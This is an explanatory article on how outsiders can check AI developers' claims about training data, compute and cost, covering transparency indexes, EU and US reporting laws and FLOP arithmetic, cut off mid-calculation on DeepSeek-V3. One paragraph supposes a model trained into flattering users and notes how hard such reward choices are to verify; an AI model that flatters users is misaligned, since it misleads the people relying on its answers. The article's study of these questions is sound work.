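# Checking what AI developers say about how their models were trained

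## What developers report about training and what checking it means

Companies and research groups that build AI models usually publish something about how they made them, such as a hundred-page technical report, a short "model card" on a download site, a reply to a government questionnaire or one sentence in a launch announcement. A training claim is any such statement about the data, computing power, methods or earlier models behind a model. Copyright owners read training claims to find out whether a developer used their work, regulators to decide which rules apply, investors to estimate costs, and other researchers to judge whether a good result came from a better method or from more data. Very few of these readers can observe the training itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, attributes the main gaps in outsiders' knowledge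 of AI development to a lack of public information about how developers work.

### How a training run proceeds

A language model is a neural network whose parameters, a very large set of numbers, determine how it turns an input into an output. Most parameters are "weights", the strengths of the connections inside the network, and people often use the two words interchangeably. Training is the process of setting these numbers.

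Developers first gather text from web crawls, public datasets, publishers' archives, their own users, paid writers and, increasingly, other AI models. They remove duplicates and unwanted material, then use software to split the text into tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model reads. In the next stage, pre-training, the parameters start out random and the developer feeds the model large bodies of text, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). The model predicts each next token, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters to make the right continuation more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Pre-training produces a base model, which is fluent but not yet much use as an assistant.

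Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, such as good answers to users' questions. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for this later training, uses 9.01 million samples and 44.5 billion tokens, whereas pre-training commonly takes trillions of tokens. If a stronger model wrote the examples, the technique is called distillation. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts instead of learning from written answers. A person or a program scores the attempts, and the training strengthens whatever scored well. The score, or reward, may be based on human preferences or an automatic test, such as whether code runs correctly.

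During training, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights at one moment, so they can go back if something breaks. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), the technical report on a model called Evon, records that its developers discarded one stretch of fine-tuning because of a data-splitting error and rebuilt the sequence. They later restarted from an intermediate checkpoint because an error measure worsened in the ones after it. The released model descends only from the checkpoints they kept. The abandoned work also used chips and time, which matters for any statement about the resources used to make a model.

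The table shows roughly how much a developer could report. It draws on the questions that Wan, Klyman and colleagues put to companies in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) and the recordable facts that Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos list in *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026).

| Part of the work | What a developer can report |
|---|---|
| Data gathering | Sources, licences and payments, crawler name and opt-out rules, filtering methods, languages, number of tokens |
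| Pre-training | Number of parameters, tokens processed, compute, type and number of chips, duration, energy |
| Fine-tuning | Number and origin of the examples, the base model, any teacher model used for distillation |
| Reinforcement learning | The tasks, the aim of the reward, who or what did the scoring |
| The run as a whole | Code and settings, random seeds, start and end times, logs, checkpoints, total cost |

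Reports about compute often use two units, FLOP and GPU-hours. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, and training compute is the total number of FLOP in a run. Developers and analysts often estimate it by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, then by six. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies this rule to Qwen3-8B, a small open model with 8 billion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, and gets 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The largest runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to a Safety Report estimate cited in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. A GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour, so 2,000 chips running for 30 days make 1.44 million GPU-hours. GPU-hours measure how long the developer occupied the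 chips, and a run with more GPU-hours doesn't necessarily perform more FLOP, because no run uses a chip's full speed.

### Disclosure, accuracy and verification

Suppose a developer describes its model as "trained on 10 trillion tokens of licensed text". That amount is unremarkable, since *ÜberWeb* lists models trained on anywhere from 1 trillion to 36 trillion tokens. The published sentence is a disclosure, and anyone scoring developers on whether they reveal the size and legal basis of their data could award points for it.

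Checking whether the sentence is accurate first requires deciding what would make it accurate. Ten trillion tokens might be ten trillion different ones, or two trillion used five times each. "Licensed" might mean that publishers sold the right to train on their archives, or only that the text carried some kind of licence, perhaps one that forbids commercial use. Most readers will also assume that the model was trained only on licensed text, but the sentence could be true even if it was trained on other text as well.

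Verification means testing a developer's claim against evidence that the developer does not control. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, uses the word in much the same sense, to mean confirming whether a specific claim, such as a training compute figure, is true. For the invented claim, a checker could compare the token count with the dataset and the logs of the run, if there was some reason to believe that the logs belonged to this model. To check the word "licensed", they would need contracts, preferably from the publishers as well, and some way of matching the contracts to documents.

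When a developer lists its training data, the implied claim that it used nothing else is by far the hardest part to check. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, divide the checking of data disclosures into precision (whether the listed data was really used in training) and recall (whether the list is complete). They consider recall very difficult to verify for anyone who does not already know which missing data to look for. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust that would supply training data, points out a simple evasion, in which a developer could train on a private scrape of the web first and on the trust's data afterwards. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, gave the name "Proof-of-Training-Data" to the general problem of finding a procedure that lets a trainer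 convince a verifier of what data produced a given set of weights.

Food labelling provides some evidence of what happens when companies must disclose information but little of it is checked. Shen and colleagues report that the US Food and Drug Administration sampled products at random in 1994 and found that 48% misrepresented their vitamin A and C content. The agency nevertheless stopped using random sampling to verify labels.

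### Five ways a claim can mislead

A developer's claim about training can mislead a reader even if the developer didn't lie. It helps to distinguish the ways a claim can mislead, because a check that catches one may miss another.

1. The claim is false. A developer reports 10 trillion tokens, and its logs show 14 trillion.
2. The claim is true but narrower than readers assume. "Training took 2 million GPU-hours" covers the final run and leaves out eight months of experiments and two abandoned attempts.
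3. The claim omits something material. A data summary correctly lists web pages, books and code, but not the 300 billion tokens that came from a competitor's model.
4. The claim is too vague to be false. "We trained on a diverse range of high-quality sources" is compatible with any dataset at all.
5. The claim was true of an earlier version. In March a model card rightly states that no customer conversations went into the training. In September the developer fine-tunes the model on customer conversations and keeps both the name and the card.

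Even if an auditor confirmed the 2 million GPU-hours exactly, readers who took that figure for the total would still be misled. Wan and colleagues therefore ask separately for the compute used in the final run and the compute including research and experiments. Much of the dispute over the training cost that the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported comes from the same difference.

Vague answers are fairly common. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), a study of what vendors tell public bodies about their AI products, quotes a maker of object-detection software as saying that its datasets came from "proprietary methods" and that their collection was legal and "exceeding industry best-practice standards". This answer received the lowest of three scores. A writing-support company received the highest score for stating that it trains on a random, de-identified sample of text from free, non-business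 accounts. That statement is worth checking because a single business customer's document in the sample would prove it wrong.

Even verified statements can become outdated, since developers keep fine-tuning models after release. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and want findings to expire automatically once their assumptions no longer hold. Tan and colleagues observe that developers rarely link a training claim cryptographically to the file it describes. Without that link, a reader cannot be sure that a model card describes the file they downloaded.

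### What traces training leaves

How far a checker can get depends largely on what the training left behind, and where.

Large training runs need chips, buildings and electricity, so their total compute leaves physical traces, and other companies hold much of the paperwork. Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026), in *FALC*, a catalogue of evidence for criminal investigators who deal with AI systems, note that rented hardware leaves contracts, payments and usage logs. Buying a dataset similarly leaves evidence of negotiations, a payment and possibly a download record on the seller's server. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe how inspectors could visit data centres and count the chips. Such evidence shows capacity better than use. A hall of 20,000 chips limits how much computation its owner can have done there in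 a year, but the chips might have been training one model, training ten, or answering customers' questions. Scher and Thiergart think that if a well-resourced state were trying to hide these activities, it would probably be difficult to distinguish them using outside measures such as power consumption.

A claim that a large training run did not happen is harder to verify. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes "compute accounting", in which a developer shows that none of its recorded workloads contributed to such a run and that these workloads account for all the capacity of its data centres. This would fail if the developer left even one data centre off its list.

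Training on a particular text may leave a trace in the model itself. Models tend to fit recently seen training data unusually closely for a while, and Choi and colleagues use this tendency, which a verifier with the right checkpoints can measure. But the trace is unreliable. Shen and colleagues explain that a model can memorise a document without ever reproducing it, so failing to find a match proves very little. A match is not quite proof of use either. The same passage often turns up in several sources, as Shen and colleagues also explain, and models have produced passages word for word that were not in their training data.

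It is hard to establish that a text was absent from training, because a model may show no trace of a text it was trained on. If a developer declares "we used no pirated books," the lack of any trace of such books is therefore weak support for the claim. Good evidence about the declared data doesn't help much either. Liu and Sharma (2026), who propose a system for certifying training runs in *Training Witnesses*, point out that a model can show every sign of having learned the declared data in the declared order and still have had undeclared data mixed in. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed verifying that a developer did not use a given dataset among the questions for future research.

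The choice of reward leaves almost no evidence that a checker can use. A claim such as "we never rewarded the model for flattering users" is hard to check because the weights contain only the effects of the scoring rule, mixed with the effects of everything else in training. A flattering model may have picked up the habit from its pre-training text, and a blunt one may have been rewarded for flattery but lost the habit in a later round of fine-tuning. Re-running part of the training is a natural way to check other stages, but it fits badly here because reinforcement learning often generates its data as it goes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) excludes such training from that method. A checker is left with the developer's own code, logs and staff.

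The same goes for many facts about how people supplied the data. Shen and colleagues note that questioning a model cannot reveal whether individuals consented to the use of their data or what the annotators earned. They expect pressure to check developers' statements on these matters to come from complaints by workers, vendors and consumers who know the statements are false.

### Why developers misstate and why they keep secrets

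Developers can have reasons to overstate or understate the resources they used in training. A low cost figure makes their engineering look clever, while a high one may persuade investors that rivals cannot easily follow. Depending on the audience, a developer can gain prestige from having the biggest training run or the most frugal one. Where a law imposes duties on models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, a developer near that threshold gains by reporting less. US export controls restrict the sale of advanced AI chips to some countries, so a company that obtained restricted chips anyway has reason to understate their number or name a different type. These are inferences from incentives, not evidence that any particular developer gave a false figure.

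Copyright liability gives developers a reason not to disclose their training data. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion. Shen and colleagues compare this kind of liability with the penalties for violating AB 2013, California's law on training-data disclosure. They expect the state to enforce it through a statute with a maximum penalty of $2,500 per violation. Since full disclosure can invite a lawsuit, a developer may rationally prefer to break the disclosure law. Developers can have a similar reason to conceal distillation. OpenAI's terms of use forbid customers from using its outputs to develop competing models, so a developer that did so has little reason to name the teacher model. Developers also have a reason to hide the presence of test questions in their training data, since these inflate a model's scores.

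Yet plenty of secrecy is legitimate. Data mixtures and training settings are trade secrets that competitors would copy, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that protecting them sometimes requires limits on disclosure. Training data can also contain personal information, which publication would spread further. Brundage and colleagues add that some details could help attackers get around a model's safeguards. Outsiders can't tell from a developer's silence whether it is protecting trade secrets or hiding pirated material, so silence is weak evidence of either. Brundage and colleagues argue that confidentiality does not rule out checking, since companies already open sensitive records to financial auditors, prospective buyers and security testers under contracts that control what they may pass on.

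## What transparency indexes and reporting laws check

AI companies publish some claims about training only because someone asked for them. Researchers score the companies on how much they publish, and legislators in Europe and the United States have started to require them to publish some information. The resulting figures look more official than those in a launch announcement, and other people reuse them in cost estimates and policy papers. How much more trust they deserve depends on whether anyone compared them with evidence from outside the company.

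The main scorecard is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, published by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley and Princeton. It scores companies that develop foundation models, which are large general-purpose models on which people build other products. It has 100 indicators, such as whether the company disclosed the size of its training data, and a company earns one point for each adequate answer. Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies for the 2025 edition, and seven submitted reports: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. That was 30%, down from 74% a year earlier, according to the website of Stanford CRFM, the centre that hosts the project (*The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

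The team compiled reports for six more companies (Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI) from public sources: company websites, model cards, research papers, code repositories and filings with regulators. Like the submitted reports, these contained the developers' own statements, and compiling them added no independent evidence for those claims.

### How one figure earned its point

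IBM scored 95 out of 100, the highest score in the index's history. Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* reproduces the company's answers beside the scores. It lists 5.66 × 10²³ FLOP for the final training run of Granite 3.0 8B, a small open model. IBM calculated this figure by multiplying a measured rate of 6.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per GPU-hour by 832,102 GPU-hours.

Companies had four weeks to prepare their answers, and up to two more if they asked. Two members of the index team then scored each answer independently. To earn the point for this indicator, a company had to state an amount in suitable units, to at least one significant figure, and describe how it had measured or estimated it. IBM did so and received the point. The scorers' written justification consists only of the number, "5.66 x 10^23 FLOPs".

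Each company then saw its provisional scores and had a week to respond. On average, companies clarified, corrected or updated 18.9 answers, and their scores rose by 9.71 points. Shortly before publication, the team sent the finished reports back to the companies for what Wan and colleagues call "final validation". IBM therefore supplied the figure and was also the last to review it. The procedure that Wan and colleagues describe includes no step for comparing figures with logs or invoices, or for questioning the company's suppliers.

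The two scorers agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions in 2025. This is a respectable rate, but it measures how consistently they judged whether an answer met the rule. It doesn't show that the answers were true, because the scorers would agree just as easily about an invented number if it had the right units.

Wan and colleagues do mention accuracy once, when describing an AI agent that helped them search for public information. They say human judgement was still essential for verifying "the relevance and accuracy of discovered information". They mean whether the agent had found a real and pertinent company statement, not whether the statement was true. For the first edition in 2023, the team collected public information about 10 companies and invited them to rebut their scores. In 2024, companies wrote their own reports and could include facts they had never published. Those reports added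 new information on 16.6 indicators per company on average. The 2024 reports often support such a fact only with a note that the company disclosed it as part of the index, so the only source given is the company's own disclosure.

IBM's answers show why a point in the index doesn't confirm what a developer says. Stanford CRFM (2025) lists the scored model as Granite 3.3, but the compute figure is for Granite 3.0 8B. IBM released three updates between the two, and it says such updates can include new fine-tuning or further pre-training. The figure may therefore be correct for the older version but leave out training that went into the newer one.

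Much else in the report also depends on the 832,102 GPU-hours. IBM used that total to calculate electricity use, from which it calculated carbon emissions and water use. It also used the total to calculate costs, at an assumed market price of $2.25 per GPU-hour. Including those for compute and training time, six points depend largely on this one unchecked number. The number is also hard to reconcile with IBM's statements that it used 768 Nvidia H100 chips and that training lasted 120 days. Running constantly, that many chips would log about 2.2 million GPU-hours in 120 days and would reach 832,102 in about 45 days. There may be an innocent explanation, such as long pauses or periods when most of the chips were doing something else, but the scorers awarded the points for hardware and duration without recording any explanation.

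### The indicators closest to verification

Four of the 100 indicators concern things that could help an outsider check a training claim. Thirteen companies together earned three of the 52 possible points on these indicators, and IBM earned all three.

The first is external data access, for which a company must name at least one financially independent party that can see its training data directly. IBM named Red Hat, which is its own subsidiary, and Schellman, a firm that audited it for certification under ISO 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI. Schellman's access is better than IBM's word alone, because somebody outside the company could look at the data. But a company earns the point for access alone, so IBM did not have to say which datasets Schellman examined or whether it compared them with the published list. An audit of management practices need not include examining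 the datasets or making that comparison. Writer and AI21 both answered that no third party had access, and neither received the point.

The data replicability indicator requires a developer to list all training data that is publicly available or obtainable from third parties, with directions for getting it. IBM's technical report has several pages of links to such data. A researcher could follow them and look for pirated books or benchmark questions in the datasets. But the researcher could not rebuild the whole training set, because the indicator does not cover data that a company developed internally. The links also would not prove that IBM trained on these datasets and no others.

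To earn the point for code access, a company must release code that lets others train and run the model. Under the scoring note, this code "does not need to match the code used internally". IBM earned its point with what the scorers called representative code, so someone who ran it and got a different model would learn little about IBM's claims.

No company earned the point for train-test overlap, the share of a benchmark's questions that also appear in the training data. To earn it, a developer would have to report the overlap for every capability test whose results it publishes and explain its method of measurement. IBM replied that it had not measured the overlap for its Granite 3 models and promised a report on Granite 4. Even if a developer published a figure, an outsider without the training data could not repeat the measurement.

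### Points for a figure that someone else holds

Developers often rent their chips, and the cloud company may have the electricity readings. In earlier editions of the index, a developer could therefore lose a point for missing information it didn't control. To fix this, the 2025 edition awards the point if the developer discloses that it lacks the information and names the party that would have to supply it. If a contract forbids disclosure, clearly saying so is generally enough too.

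In 2024 the Israeli developer AI21 Labs reported that training its Jurassic-2 model took 6.00 × 10²³ FLOP, used 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity and emitted "2-300" tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Labs* (2024) records a point for each figure. The scorers read the carbon range as starting with a 2 or a 3, so presumably as 200 to 300 tonnes. The electricity figures support that reading, since at the US grid average of 0.39 kilograms per kilowatt-hour used in IBM's report, the training would have produced between 222 and 296 tonnes.

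The 2025 equivalent, Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Transparency Report*, covers a newer model, Jamba 1.6, and gives none of the three figures. For compute, AI21 wrote "Not Disclosed". For electricity and carbon, it wrote that its cloud providers run sustainability programmes and linked to them. The scorers gave no points because AI21 had neither estimated the amounts nor explained which information it lacked. AI21 would probably have earned the energy point if it had written that Amazon and Google, which supplied its chips, would not give it the electricity readings, though readers would still not have known how much energy was used. It did earn a point this way on another indicator, by stating that contracts prevented it from revealing what it paid its data suppliers.

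AI21's 2024 figures described a different model, and the company didn't withdraw them. Wan and colleagues still count the change as a regression because AI21 had been willing to publish such numbers and no longer was.

The rule has some merit. A developer that admits it doesn't know is more useful than one that makes up an estimate, and if the developer names its cloud company, a later investigator knows where to look. But the total score combines points for figures with points for explaining why there is no figure, and a reader who sees only the total can't tell them apart.

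### Why score disclosure alone

An index that awarded points only for proven claims would have very little to score. Participation is voluntary, and ten of the companies contacted in 2025 declined or did not reply, including one that said its team was too busy. Asking for logs and contracts would probably have led several more to decline. Even without such checks, the index's team needed a year to complete the edition.

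The better argument for the index's approach is that other people can contest a figure once a company publishes it. Writer, which sells AI software to businesses, earned every available point for compute. Stanford CRFM's *Writer Transparency Report* gives the final run of its Palmyra X5 model as 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and 340,000 GPU-hours. For both figures to be right, each chip would have had to average about 980 trillion operations a second. That is almost exactly the maximum speed of an H100 at the 16-bit precision common in training, and roughly three times that of the older A100, but real runs fall well short of the maximum. Writer also described its chips as a mixture of A100s and H100s in one answer and as 512 H100s in the next.

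Writer's statements about experiments are also hard to reconcile. The company reported 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the final run and the research leading up to it, 25 times the figure for the final run alone. But it told the index team that the model cost $7–8 million, with about $6 million for compute and only about $1.5 million for research and development.

At least some of Writer's figures must be wrong or mean something other than what they appear to mean. Nothing here suggests an intention to deceive, and different people at Writer may have answered different questions using different definitions. Readers can find the problem with simple arithmetic because Writer published its numbers and explained where they came from. They can't do the same check for Anthropic's Claude 4 or OpenAI's o3, whose developers earned no points for compute. The 13 companies averaged 26% for compute and 15% for the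 properties of the training data, and Wan and colleagues observe that developers disclose least about the models thought to have used the most compute.

This creates a perverse incentive. A company that invents a plausible number earns the same point as one that measures carefully, while a company that honestly declines to give a number earns none. The risk that an employee, a supplier or a competitor will later expose an invented number discourages companies from making one up, as does the risk of a consumer-protection case in some places. Both risks are small for a company that publishes just one figure, with no method and nothing to compare it with.

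### What reporting laws add

A law can force companies that would ignore an index to disclose information, and it can punish them for lying. The main laws differ considerably in how far they do either for claims about training.

| Law | Who must report | Penalty for falsehood | Who may inspect | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | European Commission, through its AI Office | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 |
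| California AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI available to Californians | None of its own | Nobody | January 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP | Up to $1 million per violation for the largest developers, mainly for statements about catastrophic risk | Nobody has a general right to see training records | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers of the most compute-intensive models | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | A new state office assesses developers | January 2027 |

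The EU AI Act comes closest to providing for verification. It applies to "providers", meaning companies that put a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. Every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of the content used to train it. The Commission's template asks for the main kinds of source, including public datasets, licensed material, crawled websites, user data and synthetic data. For crawled material, a large provider lists the top 10% of internet domains by amount of content taken. The summary gives the overall quantity of data only in broad bands, one of which runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so a developer's figure could be wrong by a factor of a thousand and still fall in the correct band.

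A copyright owner whose website falls outside the top 10% will not find it in the summary, and its absence doesn't show whether the developer used it. Under the Act's explanatory recitals, the AI Office should monitor whether providers have met their duties without checking the training data work by work for copyright compliance. The public summary is therefore mainly useful as a source of leads for people who already suspect something.

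Wan and colleagues point out that the Act requires little else to be public. Providers must keep technical documentation on their data, compute and energy use and give it to the AI Office if it asks, although providers of many open models are exempt from this requirement. Google told the index team that publishing FLOP figures could help competitors work out its methods, but that objection has much less force against a confidential report to a regulator. Confidentiality also means that only the regulator can check whether these figures are consistent with each other, whereas outsiders can check Writer's.

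### The EU's compute threshold

A model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk" under the Act, and its provider has extra duties on safety testing, security and incident reporting. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. If the provider doesn't, the Commission can designate the model on its own initiative, but it first has to find out that the model qualifies.

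Guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025 let providers estimate compute from the hardware they used or from the size of the model and its training data. Either estimate should be accurate to within 30%, in the provider's best judgement. That margin seems reasonable for a quantity that few people measure directly, but a provider that used 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP could estimate 8 × 10²⁴ in good faith and conclude that it was below the threshold.

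The definition of training can affect the total far more than the margin of error does. Writer's figure for its final run is about an eighth of the threshold, while the figure that includes its experiments is three times the threshold. The Act's recitals include work intended to improve the model before release, such as pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, but don't mention abandoned experiments. To check a notification, a regulator would therefore need to decide which jobs count before checking the provider's addition.

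### What the AI Office can demand

The AI Office's powers over general-purpose models became enforceable on 2 August 2026. *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, lists powers to request information and documents, access models for evaluation, order that problems be corrected, and impose fines.

According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission may ask a provider for the documentation the Act requires, or for any additional information it needs to assess compliance. It may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider first. A scientific panel that advises the Commission can also prompt a request. The request must state its purpose and legal basis, set a deadline, and mention the fines for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The provider remains responsible for any answer its lawyers give on its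 behalf.

The words "incomplete" and "misleading" let the Commission fine a company for an omission as well as for a lie. An index's publisher has no comparable power. The Commission could also request the scheduling logs behind a compute figure and the contracts behind a licensing claim, then look for contradictions between them, much as a reader can with Writer's public answers.

All this evidence would still come from the company under examination. Article 91 covers requests to the model's provider, and does not mention the cloud company that rented out the chips or the publisher that sold the text. Access to the finished model could help test its abilities and perhaps find traces of particular documents, but it would not reveal how many GPU-hours the training took. The threat of a fine deters false answers best when the company believes the Commission might discover the truth some other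 way, for example from a former employee.

Staffing may be the tighter limit. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the policy organisation Pour Demain, which found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate for its coming enforcement work. The report recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The office also has to cover safety, security and copyright, so checking the accuracy of training figures seems unlikely to be its first priority.

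By December 2026 the powers had been in force for only four months. Requests for information can stay confidential, so outsiders may not hear of the first ones, and the lack of a well-known case so far is weak evidence of how the office will behave. Delays to other parts of the Act do not affect these powers. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that amendments postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, but those rules concern uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, not the training of general-purpose models. The same article notes that the Commission opened an investigation of X in January 2026, under a different law, over sexualised images made with its Grok tool. That case concerns what a model produced, which anyone can see, so it does not require establishing how the developer trained the model.

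### California's data law and the xAI challenge

California's AB 2013, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a high-level summary of their training datasets. Developers must say, for example, where the data came from, roughly how many data points it contains, whether it includes copyrighted or personal material, and whether they bought or licensed any of it. The law applies to small companies and free products as well as the leading developers.

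AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own for a false summary and gives no official the right to inspect the datasets behind one. The state would have to rely on general consumer law, which carries modest penalties. Like the index, AB 2013 produces statements that someone else may later test, but refusing to take part is illegal under the law.

The litigation so far has been about whether California may require the statements at all. xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, sued the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) reports that the company invoked the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments. xAI objects that the state is compelling it to speak, destroying the value of its trade secrets and failing to make clear what it must disclose.

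In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's AI training data law while xAI's case against it continued. He found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* (2026) stresses that the ruling did not declare the law constitutional.

xAI appealed to the federal Ninth Circuit court. In its opening brief of 15 May it called the decision "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. Bonta replied in July that AB 2013 requires facts that help consumers choose between models. MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) quotes him as calling this "classic commercial speech", a category that US governments may regulate more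 freely than political or artistic speech. Outside groups then joined in. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), which describes the free-speech organisation's own brief, argues that large technology companies control what the public can learn about their systems and that transparency laws can break this hold.

The appeal could affect how well developers' summaries can be checked, though it won't settle whether any summary is accurate. If xAI wins on trade secrets, states may struggle to require details specific enough to check. If California's view prevails, developers will find it harder to defend false summaries, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech. Even then, the law would require only high-level summaries and provide no inspectors to check them.

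### Laws about the largest models

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both cover developers based on training compute, but neither is mainly about how developers train their models. SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including later fine-tuning. They must publish a report when they release such a model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon.

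Unlike AB 2013, SB 53 expressly forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for the largest developers, about whether they follow their own framework. It exempts statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. A false token count would not violate this prohibition unless it misrepresented catastrophic risk. SB 53 also does not require developers to publish their training compute, so a company close to the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold makes the first judgement about whether the law applies to it, and outsiders may never see the calculation. Whistleblower protections may reveal more about compute than any formal inspection, since the staff who ran the training know how much they used.

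Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing changes that brought it closer to SB 53. From 1 January 2027, it requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The state's attorney general will be able to sue over missing reports and false statements, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will assess the companies and publish annual reports. The developers' reports concentrate on safety, so how much the office learns about training will depend on how it uses its powers.

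### When the required information does not exist

One objection to both indexes and laws is that developers may not have the information they are asked to disclose. AB 412, a separate California bill introduced in 2025, would make developers document the copyrighted works in their training data and answer copyright owners who ask about their works. Opponents, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argued that developers could not comply because no usable record connects registered copyrights to the text and images on the web. A crawler may collect a photograph with no author's name, or a novel copied on to a forum under another title. On this view, failure to produce a complete list is not evidence that a developer is hiding something, because it never had such a list.

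The index's reports provide some support for this. IBM could not identify the language of 6.9% of its non-code documents, and identifying a document's language is much easier than identifying its owner. IBM had also never calculated an overlap figure for its Granite 3 models. Writer said its cloud providers had not told it whether they used cleaner electricity. In cases like these, compulsory reporting may produce a guess that looks more precise than it is, and a regulator who later tested the guess would be testing how the developer made the estimate.

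But the objection covers much less than developers sometimes want it to. A company that trained a model must have known how many tokens it used, and it has contracts for the data it bought and bills or scheduling logs for the chips. It can publish a list of the web domains it crawled without knowing who owns every page. Some information is missing only because nobody kept it, and a law could require developers to keep it. That requirement would have to apply before training begins, because a developer asked for a summary afterwards cannot recover logs it has already deleted.

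## Checking compute and cost figures by calculation

The arithmetic that shows a conflict in Writer's figures works for any developer that publishes enough about its model and its chips. The two standard ways to estimate training compute use either the size of the model and the amount of data, or the chips and how long they ran. An outsider with the numbers for both can check whether the estimates agree. To check a cost figure, they must also choose a price for the chips' time and decide which work to include in the cost.

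### Two estimates of the same quantity

The operation count is the earlier rule of thumb, limited to active parameters:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide by a research group that keeps a database of AI models, explains the six in the formula. When a model processes a token, each parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition, or two operations. The training program then works backwards through the network to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations. The formula counts only "active" parameters because mixture-of-experts models consist largely of many small sub-networks, called experts, and only a few of them are used for any given token. If a developer trains on the same data twice, the tokens count twice.

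The hardware estimate uses facts about the machines:

training compute ≈ number of chips × running time × peak speed × utilisation

Multiplying the first two factors gives GPU-hours. Peak speed is the manufacturer's figure for the most arithmetic a chip can do in a second. It depends on how many bits the chip uses to store each number, and halving the bits typically doubles the speed, according to the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service. Utilisation is the share of that peak that a run achieves. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as the typical range for large runs. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips.

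*Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a paper advising governments, lists enough figures for a quick check on Apertus-70B, an open Swiss model. Training its 70 billion parameters on roughly 15 trillion tokens would take about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations (FLOP). Its developers report about 6 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H200 chips, so each chip must have averaged about 290 trillion operations a second. That is about 30% of the H200's peak for 16-bit numbers, at the bottom of the usual range.

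Agreement between the two estimates is evidence because they normally come from different records. The token count comes from the people who prepared the data, and the GPU-hours come from the software that schedules jobs on the chips. If somebody drops a zero or forgets a stage of training in only one set of records, the implied utilisation becomes implausible. The Joint Research Centre compared 23 pairs of estimates and found that the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. It proposes that developers report both estimates to regulators, since a large gap could be a sign of undercounting. The European Commission accepts either one alone.

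But agreement is much weaker evidence against a deliberate lie, because a developer can do the same multiplication and choose a false token count and a false number of GPU-hours that are consistent with each other.

### DeepSeek-V3 worked through

The most disputed training figures of recent years belong to DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company states that the model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and that pre-training used 14.8 trillion tokens. The operation count is therefore:

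6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

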